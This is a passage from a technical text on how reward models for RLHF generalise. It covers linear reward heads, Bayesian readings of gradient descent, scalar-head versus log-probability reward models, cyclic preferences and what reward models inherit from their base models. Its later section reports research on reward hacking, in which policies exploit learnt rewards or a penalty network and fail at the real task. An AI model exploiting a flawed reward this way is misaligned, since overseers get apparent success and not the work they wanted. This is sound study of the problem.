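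To see what training does, suppose that h stays fixed and only u changes. Razin and colleagues show that one step on a comparison then changes the reward of any response, including one that no labeller has seen, by

η × g × h·(h_chosen − h_rejected).

The learning rate η sets the step size, and g is the probability the model currently gives the wrong choice. The head u moves only along the difference between the two compared representations. Any part of u at right angles to every difference in the data keeps its random starting value, however long training lasts.

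Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, find the same problem in a related model with linear rewards. When the representations in the data do not span the whole space, no method can identify the true reward weights. They argue that this is usually the case, because limited prompt variety confines the representations to a small part of the space.

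For example, suppose h has two features, quality and length, and the base model encodes length at twice the scale of quality. A labeller prefers an answer that is one unit better and one unit longer than the alternative, so the difference in h is d = (1, 2). Training continues until u·d = 2.5, when the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 92%.

Write u₀ for the starting head. Training can only add a multiple of d, and d·d = 5, so the finished head is

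u = u₀ + ((2.5 − u₀·d) / 5) × d.

Averaged over random starts, the learned weights for quality and length are (0.5, 1). Quality contributes 0.5 to the margin of 2.5 and length contributes 2, although the comparison contains no evidence about which of them the labeller cared about. In general, if the base model encodes length at k times the scale of quality, length contributes k² times as much to the margin, because both its learned weight and its feature value are k times as large.

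Now let the model compare a short good answer with a long poor one. The difference is (1, −2), and the difference in reward is

−1.5 + u₀·(1.6, −0.8).

Its mean over random heads is −1.5 and its standard deviation is 1.79s. With s = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.18, so in practice every head prefers the long poor answer. With s = 0.5, about one head in twenty prefers the short good one. A developer who trained ten heads with s = 0.1 could easily mistake their agreement for evidence that the reward is right.

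If the base model encoded the two features at equal scales, the trained difference would be (1, 1) and the new one (1, −1). These are at right angles, so training on the comparison would not change the reward difference for the new pair. With the same margin of 2.5, the mean difference in reward would be 0, and the heads would split evenly between the two answers. The labeller's choice is the same in both cases, so the change in result comes from the base model's encoding.

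### Where the example agrees with Bayes' rule

The same numbers follow from treating the distribution of starting heads as a prior and conditioning it on u·d = 2.5. Under that prior, u·d has variance 5s², and its covariance with the new difference u·(1, −2) is −3s². The standard formula for conditioning a Gaussian gives a mean of (−3/5) × 2.5 = −1.5 and a variance of 5s² − 9s²/5 = 3.2s², or a standard deviation of about 1.79s. Both distributions are Gaussian with the same mean and variance, so they are identical.

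Gaussian processes share this structure. *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025) writes a posterior sample as a prior sample plus a correction learnt from the data. Similarly, a trained reward head is its random starting weights plus a correction along the feature differences between compared responses. Far from those differences, only the starting weights affect the reward.

However, the labeller only made a choice, and the margin of 2.5 comes from how long training ran. A full Bayesian analysis would combine the same prior with the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice, and a single comparison would change the reward estimates much less. The last two columns of the table compare the results for the short good answer.

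| Spread of starting weights (s) | Standard deviation of the reward difference | Trained heads that prefer the short good answer | Bayesian probability that it has the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | almost none | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 5% | 39% |
| 1 | 1.79 | 20% | 34% |

With s = 0.1, the prior makes nearly equal rewards very likely, so one choice hardly changes it and the Bayesian preference probability stays close to one half. Gradient descent doesn't weigh the choice against the prior, and it pushes the margin to 2.5, more than eleven standard deviations from its prior mean. All the heads move together. The trained heads are a sample from the posterior for much stronger data than the labeller supplied.

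### Training to the limit

If training continues without a stopping rule, the starting weights matter less and less. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reviews research on which solution a training algorithm reaches when many fit the data. One of the simplest cases is a linear model with squared error and more weights than examples, where gradient descent from zero converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the two-feature example, this is (0.5, 1), the average of the trained heads.

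The Bradley-Terry loss is different, because no finite head minimises it when some head ranks every comparison correctly. Doubling such a head doubles every margin and lowers the loss further, so the weights grow for ever. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the direction in which they grow. For losses of this kind, any starting point and a small enough step size, the weights after t steps are

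u(t) = û × log t + a remainder that grows far more slowly.

The vector û is the maximum-margin separator, the shortest vector that gives every comparison a margin of at least 1. It depends only on the hardest comparisons, because the loss on the others shrinks exponentially faster, so they soon stop influencing the gradient. The direction of u therefore converges to that of û wherever training starts. Razin and colleagues apply this result to reward heads with fixed representations. After enough training, the head correctly ranks any unseen pair that û ranks correctly.

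In the two-feature example, û points along d. The mean difference for the new pair is −0.6 times the margin on the trained pair, and the random part has a standard deviation of 1.79s whatever the margin. At s = 0.5, raising the margin from 2.5 to 5 would cut the share of dissenting heads from one in twenty to about one in 2,500, without any new evidence about length.

Convergence is slow because the weights grow only logarithmically with the number of steps. If the head's weights start at zero and the steps are small, then compared with a margin of 2.5, a margin of 5 takes about 11 times as many steps and a margin of 10 takes about 1,600 times as many.

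The reward function can change substantially during training. Suppose that 99 comparisons have the difference (1, 2) and one has (1, −2), because one labeller saw a short good answer beside a long poor one and chose the good one. The maximum-margin separator is (1, 0), which gives length no weight. Repeating a comparison adds no constraint, so the separator would be the same with one comparison of each kind. But a head that starts from zero first learns to reward length. When the margin on the 99 comparisons reaches 2.5, the margin on the remaining one is about −1.4, so the head ranks the long poor answer above the short good one. If training stops there, the reward model favours length, but training for long enough removes that preference.

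Developers commonly train on each comparison only once, so standard practice is much closer to the early stage. Human choices also conflict, and if two labellers disagree about the same pair, no head can rank every comparison correctly. The loss then has a minimum along the directions that the conflicting choices constrain, and the maximum-margin result no longer gives the limit.

### Stopping early and shrinking the weights

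Stopping early has roughly the effect of a Gaussian prior centred on the starting weights. Near its minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic, with a different curvature λ in each direction. The curvature is high in directions where the compared responses differ a lot. After t small steps with learning rate η, gradient descent has covered a fraction

1 − e^(−ηtλ)

of the distance from the start to the minimum. A Gaussian prior has a similar effect. If its variance is v, the MAP estimate covers a fraction λ / (λ + 1/v). The two fractions are close when v = ηt, if the loss is a sum over comparisons, so longer training corresponds to a wider prior.

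If length and quality vary independently across the comparisons and length has twice the scale, the loss has four times as much curvature along length. Suppose the curvatures are 4 and 1 and training stops at ηt = 0.5. Gradient descent has then moved the weight on length 86% of the way from its starting value to the value that minimises the loss, and the weight on quality 39% of the way. With the matching Gaussian prior, the figures are 67% and 33%. Both methods move the weight on length further than the weight on quality, and both would barely move the weight on a third feature that hardly varies between the compared responses. Training can therefore leave many weights near their starting values even when the dataset determines all of them in principle.

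Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero rather than on the starting weights. One method in RewardUQ adds a penalty of (λ/2)|u|² to the loss of a linear head, where λ is now the strength of the penalty. If the loss is averaged over n comparisons, as is usual, the prior variance is 1/(nλ). Using the same λ with ten times as much data therefore divides the prior variance by ten, whereas a real prior belief would not depend on the amount of data.

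With weight decay, the loss has a single minimum, so every head ends with the same weights if training runs to convergence. This removes the effect of the random starting weights, including any disagreement between heads that could have revealed a direction without data. To keep that disagreement, RewardUQ trains some of its ensembles with a penalty on each head's distance from its own starting weights. This corresponds to giving each head a Gaussian prior centred on those random weights.

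The prior implied by weight decay is hard to defend if the decay also applies to the base model's weights. Under this prior, the most plausible state has all weights at zero, but a base model in that state has lost everything it learnt in pretraining.

### The penalty on summed rewards

Like Eisenstein and colleagues, RewardUQ penalises the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair to fix the undetermined constant in the reward. The penalty seems harmless because adding a constant to every reward does not change any preference.

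For a linear head, however, it can change preferences, because its gradient moves u along the sum of the two representations as well as along their difference. In the two-feature example, let the chosen response be (2, 2) and the rejected one (1, 0), so that their difference is still (1, 2). If the penalty is strong enough to make the two rewards sum to zero and the margin is 2.5, the only possible head is (−1.25, 1.875), which rewards length and penalises quality. The short good answer then scores 5 points less than the long poor one, compared with 1.5 points less on average without the penalty.

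The head has no bias term, so training can reduce the penalty only by changing the feature weights. If a bias term is added that starts at zero and trains at the same rate as the weights, the mean difference is about −3.1. If the bias trains much faster, the difference returns to −1.5. A small coefficient on the penalty also keeps the effect small.

### The dispute over Bayesian sampling

For a linear head with a fixed margin, gradient descent from a random start draws a sample from a posterior. Researchers disagree about whether something similar holds for whole networks.

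*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) argues that SGD nearly is one. It compares two probabilities for each function that fits a training set. One is the probability that SGD, started from random weights, ends at that function. The other is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of getting the function by drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit. Since the kept functions all fit the data perfectly, only the prior makes some more probable than others under the posterior.

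So that they could count functions, they used two-class tasks, such as recognising digits and classifying film reviews, and identified each function by the labels it gives to a set of test examples. In each experiment they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, each until it classified all the training examples correctly, and counted how often each function appeared. They estimated the posterior with the Gaussian process approximation for wide networks. The experiments covered several types of network.

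The two probabilities correlated closely. Posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD usually found the few functions with high posterior probability. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the prior of the untrained network. The choice of optimiser and batch size had smaller but measurable effects. However, across such a wide range, two probabilities can correlate closely and still differ by a large factor for a particular function.

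Other researchers tested the idea by drawing random weights until a set fit the data, which is called guess and check. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein repeated the work in 2024, attributed that result to flaws in the set-up, and found that guess and check did worse than training, especially with wide networks. Their training sets had at most 32 examples, because guess and check is too slow with more.

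Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict. They used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many of the weight settings that fit the training data reach each level of test accuracy. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. With 30 training examples of handwritten digits, the basic network's test accuracy was 28.5% for a typical setting that fit the data and 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 examples, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap also narrowed in most other cases, but gradient descent still led by 5 to 14 percentage points with 600 examples.

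If this pattern extends to reward models, the network's design explains least when data are scarce, which is also when the implicit prior matters most.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, settled the question for the simpler problem of recovering a matrix from a few measurements by writing it as a product of other matrices. They prove that as these factors become wider, guess and check gets worse until it does no better than ignoring the data, while gradient descent from small starting weights can still recover the matrix. But as the number of factors grows, guess and check improves until it is perfect, at least without nonlinear units and with suitably scaled weights.

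The failure with width has the same cause as the even split in the equal-scale example. In the wide limit, the entries of the random matrix become independent Gaussian variables of equal variance, so measuring some directions gives no information about the directions at right angles to them. A Gaussian process prior is therefore useful only if its kernel links the observed data to what the model must predict.

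Researchers have also studied whether the noise in SGD could make it sample weights from the posterior. Langevin dynamics, a standard sampling method, adds random noise to each gradient step and visits weights in proportion to their posterior probability. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) notes that SGD would do the same if its noise were equally strong in all directions and did not change during training. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant learning rate. In this case, SGD first approaches a minimum and then moves around it at random, and with the right settings this motion approximates the posterior.

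A linear head cannot meet the condition of equal noise when some directions lack data. Its noise comes from which comparisons enter each batch, so the noise too moves u only along the feature differences between compared responses. In every other direction, heads differ only because of their starting weights. Running SGD for longer, or averaging over its path, would give no information about the uncertainty in those directions.

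For whole networks, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the strong claim, that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, "likely false for real-world neural networks". Even Langevin dynamics would need unrealistically long runs to do this. The paper favours the weaker view that the architecture makes simple functions abundant and the optimiser picks reasonably fairly among low-loss weights. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) propose an intermediate account. They model SGD late in training as diffusion through a porous material, and conclude that it settles locally into a posterior modified to account for which regions SGD can reach.

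The evidence suggests that the architecture substantially affects which reward function a network learns, but it does not justify treating a trained network as an unbiased sample from a posterior.

### When the whole transformer is trained

Most of this evidence comes from small networks that start from random weights and train until they fit every example. Reward models usually start from a pretrained transformer and train for one pass over comparisons on which people disagree. A developer who repeats the training with new random heads changes only a tiny part of the starting weights. Even if pretraining did sample from a posterior over language models, every run would share the same sample. Consistent with this, Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with different pretraining seeds often disagree about the best response.

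The bias also depends on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues point out that their maximum-margin result is specific to gradient descent, and that Adam, a widely used alternative, has a different bias. Adam divides the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient. In the two-feature example, this removes the advantage that length had in the gradient, so both weights change by the same amount. The mean difference for the new pair is then −0.83, compared with −1.5 under gradient descent. With s = 0.5, nearly one head in five prefers the short good answer, compared with one in twenty under gradient descent. The trained heads no longer match the starting distribution conditioned on the margin, so even the linear case is no longer exact Bayesian inference.

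The hidden representations also change during training. If the network's weights move only slightly, the calculation for the linear head still works once we replace h with the gradient of the reward with respect to all the weights. The inner product of two such gradients is the neural tangent kernel. As *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes* (2019) explains, this kernel stays constant during training only in the limit of infinite width. In a real transformer, the kernel changes, and the comparisons affect which responses the model treats as similar.

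The random head also influences this process, because the gradient for the base model's weights is proportional to u. A head with very small starting weights leaves the base model almost unchanged at first, while a larger one starts to change it immediately, in a direction that depends on the random draw. The spread s therefore affects how much the base model changes early in training, as well as how much the heads disagree.

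Razin and colleagues show that when the representations also change during training, the update rule for the linear head keeps its original term and gains others that depend on the architecture. They could not interpret these extra terms in general. But the predictions they made assuming fixed representations held in experiments where all the weights were trained, which suggests that the extra terms did not cancel the effect of the base model's representations.

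## Changing how the reward is read out of the same language model

In the experiments behind that finding, Razin and colleagues trained pairs of reward models that differed only in the formula that turns the language model's output into a reward. Both models in a pair fit the training comparisons almost perfectly, so the differences in how they score new responses come from the implicit prior rather than the data.

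### Two formulas for the reward

The standard reward model described earlier is a scalar-head model. It computes

r(x, y) = u·h(x, y)

from the hidden representation of the whole prompt x and response y. A log-probability reward model has no head. Its reward is

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π is the language model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, and β is a fixed number. A response scores highly if training has made it more probable. The formula, due to Rafailov and colleagues, comes from solving the equation for the optimal policy for r and dropping the constant that depends only on the prompt. The same network can therefore score responses and write them.

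Papers call reward models with a head "explicit" and log-probability models "implicit". "Implicit" here refers to the missing head, and both types have an implicit prior. A log-probability model avoids the randomness of initializing a new head, since π equals π₀ before training and every response therefore starts with a reward of exactly zero.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, that log-probability models fit the training data about as well as scalar-head models but generalise less well. In five settings where the test data differed from the training data, the log-probability models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

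### How one comparison changes other rewards

To find the cause, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a comparison changes the reward of some other response y′ to a prompt x′. They assume that the hidden representations stay fixed and only the last layer changes. For a scalar-head model, the change is the expression from the previous section:

η × g × h(x′, y′)·(h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected)).

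The words of the new response matter only through its representation.

In a log-probability model, the last layer is a matrix with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the current representation gives that token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. If the learning rate is small, the change in reward is approximately

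η × g × β² × [Σ ρ(k, l) × h′ₖ·h⁺ₗ − Σ ρ(k, l) × h′ₖ·h⁻ₗ].

The first sum pairs every token k of the new response with every token l of the chosen one, and the second does the same with the rejected one. The vector h′ₖ is the representation from which the model predicts token k of the new response, and h⁺ₗ and h⁻ₗ are the equivalents for the chosen and rejected responses. The coefficient ρ(k, l), which lies between −2 and 2, is

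- 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 if not,
- minus the probability of token k in the place of token l,
- minus the probability of token l in the place of token k,
- plus the overlap of the two next-token distributions (the sum, over the vocabulary, of the products of their probabilities).

Identical tokens always give a positive ρ, so a new response gains reward when it uses the same words as the chosen response in a similar context. Different tokens can give a negative ρ, especially when each would have been likely in the other's place, as is often true of synonyms.

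Suppose a labeller prefers the answer "yes" to "no", and the model could also have answered "certainly" or "never". The table gives the first change in each answer's reward, in units of η × g × β² × |h|².

| Answer | Starting probability | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| yes (chosen) | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| no (rejected) | 0.1 | −1.4 |
| certainly (not compared) | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| never (not compared) | 0.1 | −0.4 |

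The reward for "certainly" falls by exactly as much as the reward for "never", even though "certainly" means the same as "yes". The training step changes only the rows for "yes" and "no", but "certainly" and "never" become less probable because "yes" gains more probability than "no" loses.

A scalar head uses the network's representation after it processes the answer. Base models tend to encode meaning in their representations, so the representation of "certainly" is probably more similar to that of "yes" than to that of "no". If it is, the reward for "certainly" rises.

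The tie between "certainly" and "never" is an instance of a theorem by Razin and colleagues. They assume fixed representations, single-token training responses, a small enough learning rate, and comparisons that both types of model can fit perfectly. Under these assumptions, gradient descent brings both types to perfect accuracy on the training set. But on pairs of tokens that never appeared as training responses, the log-probability model's accuracy stays at 0.5 throughout training, however good the base model's representations are. This is because training doesn't change the rows for those tokens, so their rewards change by the same amount. For scalar heads, the maximum-margin guarantee from the previous section also covers these unseen tokens.

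That guarantee depends on the base model. If its representation of "certainly" resembled that of "no", a scalar head would generalise in the wrong direction. Assuming one-token responses also exaggerates the problem for log-probability models, since real responses share most of their tokens with the training data.

### Tests with new wording and new subjects

Razin and colleagues then trained all the weights on responses of normal length. In the simplest experiment, each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. The chosen responses were four short sentences expressing agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected responses were four expressing disagreement. The researchers used 80 prompts for training and 40 for testing, with four base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and three random seeds.

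The scalar-head and log-probability reward models both ranked the original sentences perfectly, including on new prompts. On paraphrases of those sentences, the scalar-head models still ranked every pair correctly, but the log-probability models were right about 2% of the time.

An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, so the training must have pushed these models towards the wrong answer. One possible reason is how the sentences begin. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected training sentences. The disagreeing paraphrases begin with "I", which begins none of the training sentences. Training makes "My" less probable as a first word, which counts against the correct paraphrase. The experiment clearly demonstrates the reliance on tokens, but it provides little evidence about how often rewording would cause errors in practice.

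Razin and colleagues got better evidence on that from two larger experiments with six base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In the first, they trained on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat. They tested on held-out comparisons, on the same comparisons after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish, and on maths and code. In the second, they trained on 1,000 comparisons of maths solutions from RewardMATH. The table gives average accuracy, with judge-style models in the last column. Their reward is the probability that the language model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is good.

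| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | Log-probability | Judge-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Chat | Reworded or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% | 66.6% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% | 61.6% |
| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% | 91.8% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% | 56.3% |

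The scalar heads and the log-probability models performed equally well on held-out comparisons, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed a large difference on maths problems from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models. On these problems, the scalar heads were almost always right, while the log-probability models were close to guessing.

When the subject changed rather than the wording, log-probability models did as well as scalar heads or better. After training on chat, they scored higher on RewardBench's maths comparisons (73.7% against 51.3%) and code comparisons (83.0% against 75.4%). On RewardMATH, which is also maths, the two types tied at about 59%. The log-probability models' advantage therefore depends on the test set, and Razin and colleagues leave its cause open. Their equations explain why scalar heads do better on new wording, but they don't imply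 that scalar heads are better everywhere.

Razin and colleagues tested two other possible causes on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first is that a log-probability model uses the representations at every token of the response, some of which may be misleading because the response is incomplete at that point. Giving the scalar head the average of all the representations didn't change the pattern. The second is that a log-probability model subtracts the log-probability under the reference model. Removing the reference model from the formula didn't change the pattern either, nor did using other learning rates and values of β.

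Both types of model trained for five passes, until they ranked more than 99% of the training comparisons correctly. It is fair to compare them because both had learnt the data. The gaps could be smaller with the usual single pass over a much larger dataset.

### Whether checking an answer requires learning to write it

Some researchers had explained the weakness of log-probability models differently. Raising such a model's reward for a correct answer also makes the model more likely to write that answer. If writing correct answers is harder than recognising them, a log-probability model has a harder task than a scalar head, which only has to recognise them.

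Razin and colleagues prove that a log-probability model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while its probability of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). A model that was very unlikely to write a correct answer before training can therefore still be very unlikely to write one afterwards.

How much this result rules out depends on the margin. With β = 0.01, the value in the experiments, a margin of 0.01 is enough for a perfect ranking but can raise the odds of writing a correct answer by a factor of only 2.7. A margin of 1 over every possible incorrect answer would multiply those odds by at least e^100, or about 10^43, so the model would usually have to write correct answers too.

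But accuracy tests involve only particular pairs, so Razin and colleagues also ran an experiment. Each prompt described a network of ten points, some joined by lines. The chosen response was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route along the lines that visits every point once and returns to the start. The rejected response was an ordering of the points that is not a Hamiltonian cycle. It is easy to check whether an ordering is a Hamiltonian cycle, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network.

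After training on 1,000 of these comparisons, the log-probability models ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for scalar heads. Yet they never wrote a correct route when asked to, even for networks in the training set. Since they could rank routes accurately without being able to write them, difficulty in writing answers cannot be the general reason for log-probability models' lower accuracy elsewhere.

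### Judge-style reward models

A judge-style model also uses token probabilities, but those of "Yes" and "No" instead of the response's own words. Because the response is part of the input, the effect of a training step on a new response's reward depends mainly on how the model represents the prompt, response and question together. Razin and colleagues therefore predicted that judge-style models would handle new wording about as well as scalar heads. The judge-style models did so on chat, and they ranked all the paraphrased agree/disagree sentences correctly.

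This comparison is less controlled because the loss also changes. Judge-style training separately teaches the model to answer "Yes" for each chosen response and "No" for each rejected one. A response that beat a worse one but lost to a better one therefore gets both labels. The Bradley-Terry loss avoids this conflict because it uses only the difference between the two rewards.

Other generative reward models write out their reasoning before they judge. *GRAM* (2025) reports that generative models generalised better than scalar heads in tests on 1,000 comparisons from the training distribution and 3,000 from RewardBench. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) starts every model from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but takes a majority vote over 32 samples for each generative judgement. A scalar head computes its score once, so any advantage of the generative models could come from the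 extra computation rather than a better implicit prior.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) shows how hard it is to keep the base model the same. Its scalar-head models start from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers tried to train a generative reward model from that model too, but succeeded only with a related 49-billion-parameter model that had already learnt to reason before answering. Any difference between the two types of reward model could therefore come from the base model.

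### Preferences that a single score cannot represent

All the reward models described so far give each response one number, which forces the responses into a single ranking. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must score higher than C. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that no such score can represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

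Pooled preferences can form a cycle even if every labeller is consistent. Suppose one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts a 50% preference in each pair, although the true figure is 67%. The output would be the same if people found the responses equally good or if nobody had compared them.

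Individuals also have cyclic preferences in some experiments. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) cites several studies that found them, but notes that researchers have disputed how common they are.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single number with a vector v for each response. The probability that a labeller prefers A to B is

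σ((R v_A)·v_B),

where R rotates each pair of coordinates by 90 degrees. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the score, so the two probabilities always add up to one. If every vector has the form (r, 1), the score is r_A − r_B, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Other vectors can form cycles. With three vectors of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart, each response beats the next with probability σ(sin 120°), or 70%.

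Two coordinates cannot represent a cycle of three responses together with a fourth response that beats all three. The fourth response beats only those whose vectors lie within a half-turn on one side of its own, and the vectors of a cycle never fit within a half-turn. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, that for any fixed number of coordinates, some cycles cannot be represented together with a response that beats every member. Their model therefore adds an ordinary reward difference, which represents overall quality, to the vector score, which represents cycles.

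In Bayesian terms, a single score is a prior that gives cycles a probability of zero. No amount of data can correct this, as with the robot whose prior excluded the truth. The restriction also helps when preferences do form a ranking. For 16 responses to a prompt, a score has 15 differences to learn, while unrestricted preferences involve 120 separate pairs. If people prefer A to B and B to C, a score implies that they prefer A to C. A model that allows cycles has to infer that last preference from the vectors, which come from the base model's representations, so its implicit prior has more influence.

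Zhang and colleagues report that the vector model is almost perfectly accurate on comparisons built to contain cycles, while Bradley-Terry models do no better than guessing. The improvement on ordinary comparisons is much smaller. Huang and colleagues report a gain of 1.23% on the benchmark RewardBench 2 with a 2-billion-parameter base model. A single score therefore seems a tolerable approximation for most current test data.

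### Accurate reward models and failing policies

Nearly all of these studies evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs. Earlier work on simulated robots showed that a reward model can score very well on this measure and still produce a useless policy.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained small reward networks on 52,326 comparisons. They labeled the comparisons with a known reward function, so they could also train policies on the true reward.

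| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success rate, learnt reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a robot arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learnt reward function scored the failing policy higher than the successful one. The policies had maximised the reward they were given, so the reward function caused the failures.

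In the feeding task, for example, the true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth. In most of the training data the spoon approaches from the front, where the distance and the signed difference in position rise and fall together, so a reward based on either one fits the comparisons. The network received the signed difference as an input but would have had to compute the distance, and it learnt to reward the signed difference. The resulting policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

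The worse of two networks can even score higher on held-out pairs. In one test, Tien and colleagues measured the distance between the learnt rewards and the true one, where zero means equivalent. A larger network was closer than a smaller one on states from the training distribution (0.210 against 0.233), but further away on the states that policies reached during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598).

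In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested learned rewards by freezing them and using them to train new policies from scratch. In these tasks, the reward model usually learns alongside a policy, and people keep comparing examples of that policy's latest behaviour. With a simulated running robot, training the original policy more between rounds of comparisons improved that policy but made the new one worse. The researchers suspect that the comparisons came to consist almost entirely of good running, so the data barely constrained the reward for the clumsy movements a new policy starts with.

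The same problem appeared in a simple environment with two rooms, where the original policy rarely left one of them. A single reward network sometimes gave high rewards in the other room by accident, and many of the new policies then earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the rewards of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The original policy performed about the same with one network as with five, so its performance had not revealed the difference between the two rewards.

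These experiments used small networks and artificial labels, and most had no equivalent of the KL penalty in language-model training. Tien and colleagues tried a comparable penalty, computed by another trained network, but it worsened the results because the policy exploited that network too.

The underlying problem doesn't depend on the size of the network. Suppose that one in 1,000 responses from the reference model is bad, but the reward model gives it a reward of 10 and every other response about 0. Only 0.2% of randomly drawn pairs contain one bad and one ordinary response, so the mistake lowers the reward model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But with β = 1, the optimal policy produces the bad kind of response 96% of the time.

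Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart rewards are. Dividing every reward by 100 leaves accuracy unchanged, but the policy would then barely move from the reference model. Razin and colleagues found that scalar heads usually separated the two responses in a pair more widely than log-probability models did, even after adjusting for overall scale. They cite earlier proofs that very small differences in reward slow reinforcement learning.

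For such reasons, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, recommends checking a reward model's calibration and the behaviour it produces as well as its accuracy. Calibration means that when the model predicts a 70% preference, people agree 70% of the time. Calibration is also measured on the available comparisons, so, like accuracy, it would miss the bad response in the example. Only training a policy and examining what it does would reveal the error.

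*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) builds in that step. The method starts from a human-written reward function, trains a policy on it, and collects comparisons between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. A network then learns a correction to add to the written reward. When the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the correction could raise the reward for the preferred behaviour or lower it for the other, and the comparison doesn't determine which. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add a penalty that favours lowering, because they expect written rewards to err mostly by being too high. Standard training leaves the network to choose between reward functions that fit the data equally well, whereas this penalty makes the choice explicit. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, their method needed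 far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

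## What reward models take from their base language models

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons, with the same loss and reward formula, can still score new responses differently if they start from different language models. The first measurements of this effect used reward models that developers had already released.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. The prompt asks for a one-word value judgement, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as a response, which gives a complete ranking. This takes about 128,000 scores for a model from Meta's Llama 3 family and about 256,000 for one from Google's Gemma 2 family. Covering all two-token responses would take more than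 16 billion scores, so a complete search is practical only for single tokens.

The researchers searched ten open reward models, all built on Gemma 2 or Llama 3. Nine came from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard, and the tenth was the leading 2-billion-parameter model. Two of the ten shared a developer and preference data but had different base models. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the Llama-based one to variants of "freedom". The lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of computer code in the Llama-based one.

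To find what explained such differences, the researchers measured how similarly each pair of models ranked the tokens, then tested whether pairs were more alike when they shared a base model or developer, or were close in size or leaderboard position. The same team's follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), reports that the base model alone accounts for 27% of the variance.

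That figure does not isolate the base model's effect. When the 2025 analysis combined all four factors, the best-fitting combination explained 80% of the variance, with a coefficient of 0.69 for leaderboard position and 0.05 for the base model. But position and base model overlap heavily among the ten models, so the sample cannot show how much each factor contributes. The three highest-ranked models all use the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the next six use Llama, and the last uses the smallest Gemma.

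### Agency and communion

The follow-up replaced individual words with lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One dictionary covers agency, which means pursuing individual goals (success, ability, freedom), and communion, which means forming relationships (love, family, friendship). The researchers wrote 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and compared the median ranks of the two groups of words in the same ten reward models.

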